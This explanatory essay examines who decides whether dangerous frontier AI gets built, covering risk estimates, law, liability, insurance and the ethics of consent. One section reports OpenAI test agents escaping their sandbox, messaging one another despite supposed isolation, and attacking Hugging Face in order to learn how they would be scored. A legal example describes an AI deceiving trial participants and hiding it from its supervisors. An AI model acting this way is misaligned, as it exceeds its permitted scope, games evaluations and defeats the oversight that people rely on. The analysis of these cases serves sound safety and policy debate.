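# Who may decide to build dangerous AI: unilateral risk, collective choice and moratoria

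## Who decides today whether a dangerous AI system is built?

At the end of 2026, companies decide for themselves whether to build frontier AI systems. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those being trained to surpass them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known Western developers.

A company makes the decision in three parts. Its leadership first commits a large amount of computing power to a training run, the weeks or months in which a model acquires its abilities. The company then uses the model internally, where staff test it, write code with it and use it to help build the next one. Finally, the company releases the model to the public. Outsiders hear most about the release, but by then the model may have been running inside the company for months, and some models are never released.

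People outside the company have little say at any of these points, and least at the start. In the United States, no official has to approve a training run or the internal use of the resulting model. By late November 2026, Anthropic had on its own initiative delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Before release, developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models under a voluntary partnership, which President Trump preferred to an industry-wide mandate, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

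Explaining why someone might call such a product dangerous requires three more terms. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told TVW that the field is trying to build it and that nobody knows how to do so safely. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describing it on a podcast as ceding the future to vastly more capable systems with no way to take it back. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

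Loss of control to a superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because people might never again be in charge of their affairs. An obedient system could also cause an existential catastrophe if someone used it to make a weapon. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes these as the two broad paths that worry experts. It also notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control. The decision to build a dangerous system is therefore mostly about systems that do not exist yet, and the people making it can only extrapolate what those systems will be like.

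### What the deciders say about the odds

Insiders use *p(doom)* to mean a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given one of the most quoted estimates. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Scribner gives his range as 10 to 25%.

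In his newest statement on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. He is partly right, since a developer who treats the risk as fixed has an excuse for not reducing it. But he gives no figure for the current risk and does not say how anyone would know how small it is. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with much of the policy but complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it.

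Altman declined to give odds of extinction, telling *Fortune* in September 2026 that he did not know how anyone could estimate them. He did say that a 10% chance by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that companies should not run a risk of 8% or 6% either (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year*). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he also said in the interview that OpenAI has never taken such a risk, and that no company has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human values. But if Altman does not know how to estimate the risk, he is poorly placed to know that OpenAI has kept it below 6%.

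NDTV Profit's *Can AI Drive Humanity To Extinction?* reports that in October 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that regulation cannot be up to any one company or country. She acknowledged that AI carries risks but gave no number. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has put the risk at around 20%.

The newest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled the field repeatedly. It was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, so the answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe weakening of humanity at a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The mean is well above the median because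 a minority gave very high answers. Scher summarised the median to TVW as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which slightly overstates the result, since the question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but is powerless. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached answered, 1,489 in all, and nobody knows whether the rest are more or less worried.

None of these figures is a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, put the number between 10 and 20% in August 2026, but also said that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains the difficulty using the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock makes experts accountable by tying each forecast to an observable event with a deadline, then waiting to see whether it happens. Harford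 notes that this method is not fully satisfactory when the event is the death of everyone.

Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, on the theory that people may learn something about the larger ones from losses they can observe. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing *all* humans above 10% within a decade. Killing everyone by 2036 would also mean killing a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger gives a far worse event at least twice the odds in less time. The two estimates cannot both be right, and no available test can show which is wrong. Other estimates differ even more. Scribner cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom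 at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, published weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some of it may be. But Amodei gave his 25% estimate a year earlier, and whatever their motives, several of the people with the power to start a training run have said publicly that AI development could end in catastrophe, and have continued with it.

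### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and notify the Commission that the model exists. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order the maker to restrict or withdraw it. But the Commission does not license training runs, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

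Two American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It is unusual for a law to cover internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Both laws focus on disclosure and let a company train any model it chooses, provided it reports on time and follows its own published framework.

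Companies do not need a federal licence to train an AI model in the United States, and TVW reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. In a November essay, Amodei, who heads a leading developer, proposes a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and would let the government block models it deems unsafe. His proposal is fair evidence that federal law does not already do these things. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and outlaw superintelligence.

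Neither looks close. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the president opposes any binding AI regulation and that overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted with them, supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

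### The attack on Hugging Face

An event in 2026 shows how these decisions can affect people who had no part in them. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as *agents*, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The test environment had no intended route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

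According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

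The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says "no human directed" such actions.

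The attack is good evidence about who decides whether a dangerous AI system is built, though it is no evidence that extinction is near, since nobody died and Hugging Face recovered. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so pre-release screening would not have covered it. The European definition would probably have excluded it too. OpenAI believes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack, but it was not using them.

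In practice, the decision that exposed Hugging Face fell partly to on-call staff at OpenAI who did not know they were making it. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to unexpected agent activity in the same tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

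Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he was confident that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Outsiders know the rest largely because OpenAI chose to tell them. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that any other important removal is noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that a wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. METR did not examine the training incidents in May or OpenAI's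 own response, so the account of the missed warnings relies mainly on what OpenAI said.

### Three questions in one

*Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, an Edge essay on superhuman AI, asks whether any single company or research group should be able to decide humanity's fate. This question combines three separate complaints, so it is harder to answer than the essay suggests when it concludes that the question "nearly answers itself".

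One complaint is that whoever decides to build a dangerous AI system could not answer for an existential catastrophe, because there would be no claimant, court or money left. For a lesser harm, such as the one to Hugging Face, OpenAI could in principle pay compensation, and a court could make it pay if it had been careless. Amodei wants that sort of liability to survive any new regulation, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

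Whether the people exposed to a risk have agreed to it is separate from whether they can be compensated. Nobody asked Hugging Face if it would accept some chance of a break-in so that OpenAI could measure its models, and full compensation afterwards would not change that. People can also knowingly accept a risk for which nobody could compensate them.

An actor with enough money and everyone's permission might still be wrong about the risk. The companies making the decision also have a stake in it. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), concedes that a commercial race can make the dangers worse. The media scholar Dave Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. Even if every chief executive were impartial, their estimates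 of the risk would still differ, perhaps as widely as the published ones do. In the United States, a company that thinks the risk is negligible can start training without anyone else's agreement.

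## Can a developer be held to account for a harm it could never repay?

Courts make people pay for the damage they cause partly to compensate the victims and partly to make everyone else careful. The second purpose matters more for AI risk, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), models a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident would do harm *h*, the total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected damage, *x + p(x)h*. A firm that must pay for all the damage it causes bears that whole sum, so the level of care that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's. It will buy every precaution that prevents more expected damage than it costs, without an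 official telling it to, and it will give up the activity if the profit doesn't cover the damage that remains.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

All this assumes that the firm can pay. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full what a court orders. If its assets are *y*, and *y* is smaller than *h*, the firm will minimise *x + p(x)y* and ignore the rest of the damage. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose that an accident would cost $2 billion, and that a $5 million safety measure would make it one percentage point less likely. The utility ought to buy the measure, which prevents $20 million of expected damage, but it won't, because it can lose only its $100 million and so would save only $1 million. For the same reason, the utility may build a plant whose expected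 costs to society exceed its benefits.

The gap is much wider for extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use when they weigh safety rules, an AI system with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people carries an expected loss of $800 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, or 1/80,000 of the total. Halving the risk would be worth $400 trillion to the world but only $5 billion to the developer's owners. If halving it cost $6 billion, owners who cared only about money would refuse to pay.

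The probability cancels out of that ratio, so disagreements about p(doom) don't affect it. A developer that puts the risk at one in a million still faces one part in 80,000 of the expected loss. Valuing lives differently does change the ratio, but even at $100,000 a life the developer would face only one part in 800. Anthropic has already exceeded the trillion-dollar valuation assumed here. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That would raise its share of the expected loss from one part in 80,000 to about one part in 46,000.

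Liability law adds little to a developer's reasons to avoid causing human extinction. Nobody would be left to sue, and shareholders would lose their company whether or not the law existed. Executives would also die, which gives them a real motive for caution even without the law.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof if a court found them liable for about $20 billion after a smaller disaster, an amount that insurers could feasibly cover mostly or entirely. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale alone, so it could probably pay. It is less clear whether it could pay several hundred billion dollars, because a company's market value is not cash, and the share price would fall after the disaster.

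Shavell found a partial solution. Under *strict liability* a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took too little care, so a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. This rewards caution more, and can lead even some firms that could not pay for the full damage to take enough care. But a court has to know what proper care is, and for frontier AI nobody does. The victim must also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Under current American law, declining to build the system doesn't count as one, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A negligence rule therefore gives developers little reason to ask whether they should build the system at all.

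### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A court hearing a case about a small AI accident would also charge the developer for the much larger accident that could have happened. It would do so through *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

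In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

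An obvious objection is that a jury can't know the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to guess earlier and with less evidence. This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the estimate any more accurate. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of accident he has in mind, because OpenAI could pay for the damage and the agents had gone beyond their assignment. If a jury put the chance that such a failure might have ended in a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.001%, OpenAI would owe $10 million in punitive damages. At 1% it would owe $10 billion, and experts in the field disagree about the risk by more than that factor of a thousand.

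The scheme also depends on the small accidents happening and leading to lawsuits. If only one in ten deployments with this risk led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion rather than $2 billion to have the same effect. If a system is likely to behave well until it can do enormous damage, there may be no lawsuit, and Weil accepts that his scheme would fail in that case. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would therefore tie the award to how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk, but the jury would then have another unknown to estimate.

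For extinction, the damages would again be more than a developer could pay. If the jury had found a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, the same formula would give $160 trillion, which no company has. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for an extinction risk of at most one in 80,000. The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss would still deter developers to some extent. If a near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, a developer is ten times as likely to lose everything in a near miss as in the catastrophe, and its owners would be alive to bear the loss.

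American law doesn't allow most of this yet. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, judges distrust awards that are a large multiple of the compensation (200 times, in the clinical trial), and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and argues that it should come early because developers will change their plans only if they expect to pay. He was still presenting the package in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes the package.

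### Making developers insure

Another remedy is to ban the activity unless the firm buys insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to weigh more of the danger when deciding whether to go ahead.

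Whether insurance also makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If it can, and it lowers the premium for good ones, the customer will take them. If it can't, the customer pays the same premium with or without precautions and no longer has much to lose from an accident, so insurance can make one more likely. Shavell finds that in this case it may be better to require a minimum level of wealth instead. That helps with hazardous waste, but no developer has nearly enough wealth to cover the cost of an extinction.

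Insurers can see some of what AI developers do. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they often base their AI policies on simulated tests of how frequently a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an informal audit. Weil would require insurance cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover the model, or raise enough capital to insure itself, before deploying it, so the insurer would in effect issue the licence.

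But an insurer can also go bankrupt. It can't lose more than its own capital, so it has the same reason as the developer to ignore losses above that level. It would charge for the $20 billion disaster and perhaps the $200 billion one, but nothing extra for extinction, which would cost it no more than any other ruinous claim. If the law required cover for the full loss, the fair premium in the worked example would be $800 trillion, and the insurance requirement would amount to a ban.

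Insurers offer far less cover than either figure. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper's source, the *Wall Street Journal*, that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

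Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI risks for much of the last two years. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude these risks. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 such losses at once if one provider's system failed everywhere. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

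The number is less significant than it sounds, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, few insurers have done so, and most of these policies cover businesses that use AI rather than the developers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, also says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions. But some new policies written specifically for AI exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which include every frontier model.

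### The nuclear bargain

Some in the insurance industry have called for the American government to help cover AI liabilities, as it once did for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million. The federal government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that every operator must pay into after a serious accident at any plant.

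Trout (2024) argues for a version of this for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be strictly liable for critical incidents up to a limit, including events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout expects insurers with this much at stake to monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and even lobby for tougher regulation, though he doesn't think they can replace a regulator.

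The cap is the weak part. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that Price-Anderson limits what an operator owes without reducing the harm it could cause. A firm under a cap ignores damage above it because it won't have to pay, just as a judgment-proof firm ignores damage beyond its assets because it can't. Weil accepts that a cap may be reasonable for reactors, since engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can enforce it. Nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so he wants developers to carry as much of the worst risk as they can. He is right if the aim is prevention, but Trout's scheme looks better if the aim is to get money quickly to the victims of a $20 billion accident. The government's backing is worthless for extinction anyway, because the loss would be several hundred times the world's annual economic output.

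Legislators have done less than insurers. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. But a revised product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system need not prove that its maker was careless. In California, a developer that breaks SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value.

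### Who is to blame when thousands of people build it?

Moral blame doesn't depend on anyone's assets, but it is hard to assign when many people contribute to an outcome, as they do in government. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands*. He rejected placing all the blame on whoever is at the top, and also placing it on the organisation as a whole, which in practice excuses everybody. He held that people are responsible for outcomes they contributed to if they knew or should have known what they were doing and could have done otherwise.

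AI companies fit his description well. One engineer improves the training code, another buys the chips, and a third writes the safety test. Each can say that their share was tiny. But a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, and one ten-thousandth of that is 8,000. Dividing deaths this way is crude, because some people could leave without changing anything and others could stop the project, but it shows that even a small share of such a harm can be enormous.

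Thompson's conditions also help assign responsibility in the Hugging Face case. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop the tests in June contributed to the break-in, but they can fairly claim ignorance. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the managers who left such a decision to people who didn't know they were making it.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He allowed that a statesman might risk the whole nation to save it from destruction, but he did not allow anyone to risk everything for an improvement, which people can live without. Most of the benefits that developers promise, such as faster science and greater wealth, are improvements in this sense.

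Taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as Häggström (2025) observes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Some probability must be small enough to ignore, but there is no agreement on what it is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that anyone should rely on multiplying a minute probability by a vast loss. He also warns against applying 2% to each new model separately, because if every release carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

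Jonas's rule works better as a very strong presumption than as an absolute ban. It still counts against developers whose own leaders put the risk at 10% or more.

### Answering beforehand

Governments also make decisions whose harms they could never repay. A president who starts a war can't compensate the dead, and neither can a minister who closes schools or reopens them too early in a pandemic. In July 1945 the American government tested the first atomic bomb after its physicists had examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but in their written report, which Häggström quotes, they still described further work on the question as "highly desirable". Being able to repay the worst outcome can't be a condition for deciding, because then nobody would be allowed to decide about war or disease, and refusing to decide would also kill people.

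This is a strong objection to treating repayment as a condition of responsibility. It is a weaker defence of AI developers. People judge a war leader by whether he had the authority to act, what reasons he had, and whether anyone could have stopped him, and few AI companies would do well on the first or the last of these. Citizens can also remove a government after a failed war, hold an inquiry and put officials on trial. An extinction would end all of that along with the lawsuits. (The bomb test is the exception, and a secret wartime gamble is hardly a model to copy.)

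If nobody can answer for extinction afterwards, developers have to be held to account beforehand. They would need permission from someone entitled to give it, reasons that others can check, and an overseer with the power to refuse. Amodei's legislative proposals, from risk assessments to limits on the pace of development, are all requirements of this kind. Under such requirements, OpenAI would have had to convince someone outside the company before it resumed testing on 7 July in the Hugging Face case.

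Ordinary safety regulation would not be enough. Shavell points out that a regulator can make a firm take precautions, but a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the danger that remains, so it will take up the activity too readily. Someone therefore has to approve the activity itself as well as the precautions, and for AI that approval has to come before the training run.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it, and that they can't do so with today's tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to hide the danger from testers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably" unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research. That judgement turned out well, but "probably" is a weak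 assurance for more capable systems.

The officials who give permission could not repay an extinction either, and they might lose no more than their jobs for approving a project that ended in disaster. But the law can punish misconduct before a disaster happens. A company that conceals a bad test result or starts a training run without permission can lose the right to train models. Its executives can go to prison, a threat that, as Shavell notes, can deter people who have too little money to fear a fine. These penalties don't apply to a developer that discloses everything, gets approval and turns out to be wrong. Much of the responsibility would then lie with whoever approved the project, and with the process that gave them the right to decide for everyone else.

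## May anyone put everybody at risk without asking them?

Häggström opens his paper with a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nobody sane would say yes. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman was in a similar but worse position in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.

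Häggström lists three differences between the driver and Altman. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also much larger on both sides, since the possible loss is eight billion lives rather than four, and the possible gain is whatever good the model might do rather than five minutes. Finally, the driver asks, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people he may be endangering. Häggström argues that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone is "morally impermissible".

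Only the last difference clearly points that way. Unknown odds could be better or worse than 1%, so they count against a release only if the developer must show that the risk is small. The larger stakes also include larger possible benefits. A person with 40 years left to live loses about five months of expected life by accepting a 1% risk of death. Five minutes is far too little in return, but medical advances that added a year to everyone's life would be more than enough. The case against the developers therefore depends more on consent and the burden of proof than it seems to.

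GPT-5 didn't cause a global catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to release it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who lets a single, very heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under it. The bridge holds, but most people would still say she was wrong to allow the crossing.

### Why consent breaks down

Doctors need a competent adult's consent before they operate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the patient must receive and understand a full disclosure and agree voluntarily. A developer that asked everyone on Earth for consent could not even give them a full disclosure, because it doesn't know how large the risk is.

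The patient can also refuse the operation, and then it doesn't happen. If everyone exposed to a technology had the same power, one objector among eight billion could stop it. Hansson points out that any resident could then forbid everyone else to drive in town or to heat a house with coal, which would produce "a society of stalemates". But people who cannot refuse have not given informed consent. Häggström quotes Hansson's statement that the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

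Philosophers have looked for something between giving everyone a veto and requiring no consent. In 2008 Jukka Varelius examined whether a group could give informed consent collectively. For example, a town might hear the evidence on a proposed chemical plant and then vote. That is a sensible way to decide, but the residents who lose the vote still bear a risk they refused. The vote may give the builder authority over them, but not their consent. It also comes late, when people can accept or reject a finished plan but can no longer propose a safer one.

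Häggström says geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, is perhaps the closest parallel to superhuman AI, and cites a 2016 article by Pak-Hang Wong on what consenting to it could mean. If a country sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, nobody could opt out of the changed climate, just as nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence. Häggström accepts that individual consent can't work for such projects and asks for a democratic decision instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it, but he saw neither condition met when he wrote.

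### A fair exchange of risks

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights. If any probability were enough, nobody would be allowed to drive. A threshold would avoid this, but Nozick saw that people who regard the theft of a penny as a violation of rights have no natural place to set one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) concludes that none of the standard moral theories gives a satisfactory answer.

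Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. He doesn't think it is enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only qualified repairman has a 90% chance of dying if his employer sends him in, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in would cause fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to treat one man so unfairly.

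If every risk had to bring a net benefit to each person exposed to it, almost nothing would be allowed. A stranger's car journey, for example, usually does nothing for the people it endangers. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, and in return all of them get to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may breathe the fumes of a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere breathe the fumes of a factory that makes something she does use.

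Hansson also requires the trade to be fair. He would not accept an arrangement in which one class of people did all the dangerous work, even if its members were slightly better off than they would be outside society. His final rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking from which that person also benefits.

Frontier AI does poorly under this rule. Most people do nothing that exposes Altman to a comparable danger, so there is little mutual risk-taking. A farmer with no internet connection bears the full risk of extinction and has received very little of the benefit. Developers could reply that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole, which has made most people better off. But the rule leaves open how broadly to define the system, and a definition that broad would excuse nearly anything. The rule is more useful as a condition developers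 might one day meet by sharing the gains widely and accepting limits that others helped set.

Even a fair exchange of risks has a limit when the risk is extinction. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will save about 100 people a year, because accidents are numerous enough for luck to average out. Hansson notes that nothing can average out a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. The same is true of extinction by AI, which affects arguments on both sides. A developer can't promise that later gains will make up for the loss. Häggström calculates 8,000 expected deaths for a one-in-a-million risk, but the actual toll would never be 8,000, because either nobody or everybody would die.

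### When everyone faces the same danger

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism* judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It considers people's objections one at a time, so a million headaches can't add up to outweigh one death. But it is hard to decide when to measure the objections.

Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a permanent limp but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Under *ex ante* contractualism, objections depend on each child's prospects beforehand. Avoiding a limp is worth a one-in-a-million chance of death for every child, so nobody has a reasonable objection. Frick (2015) defends a view of this kind in *Contractualism and social risk*. Under *ex post* contractualism, objections depend on what actually happens to each person. One child will die, which is grounds for a stronger complaint than any other child's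 limp, so this view counts against the vaccine.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma. Counting actual outcomes makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, while counting only prospects, as the ex ante view does, makes it hard to see how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also fails to explain why victims of a risky practice should receive compensation.

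Extinction alters the comparison because everyone would live or die together. If AI gave each of eight billion people a separate 1% chance of death, about 80 million would die while the rest enjoyed the benefits, and the dead would have been sacrificed for the living. If everyone shared a single 1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths would still be 80 million, but no one would gain while others died.

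On the ex ante view the two cases are equivalent, because each person's prospects are the same. On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether complaints that may never arise are discounted by their probability. If they aren't, the view forbids AI however small the risk, and probably also forbids everyday acts such as crossing the street. If they are, a shared 1% risk gives each person the same objection as on the ex ante view. The two views then agree, because they differed only over whether some people may die so that others can gain.

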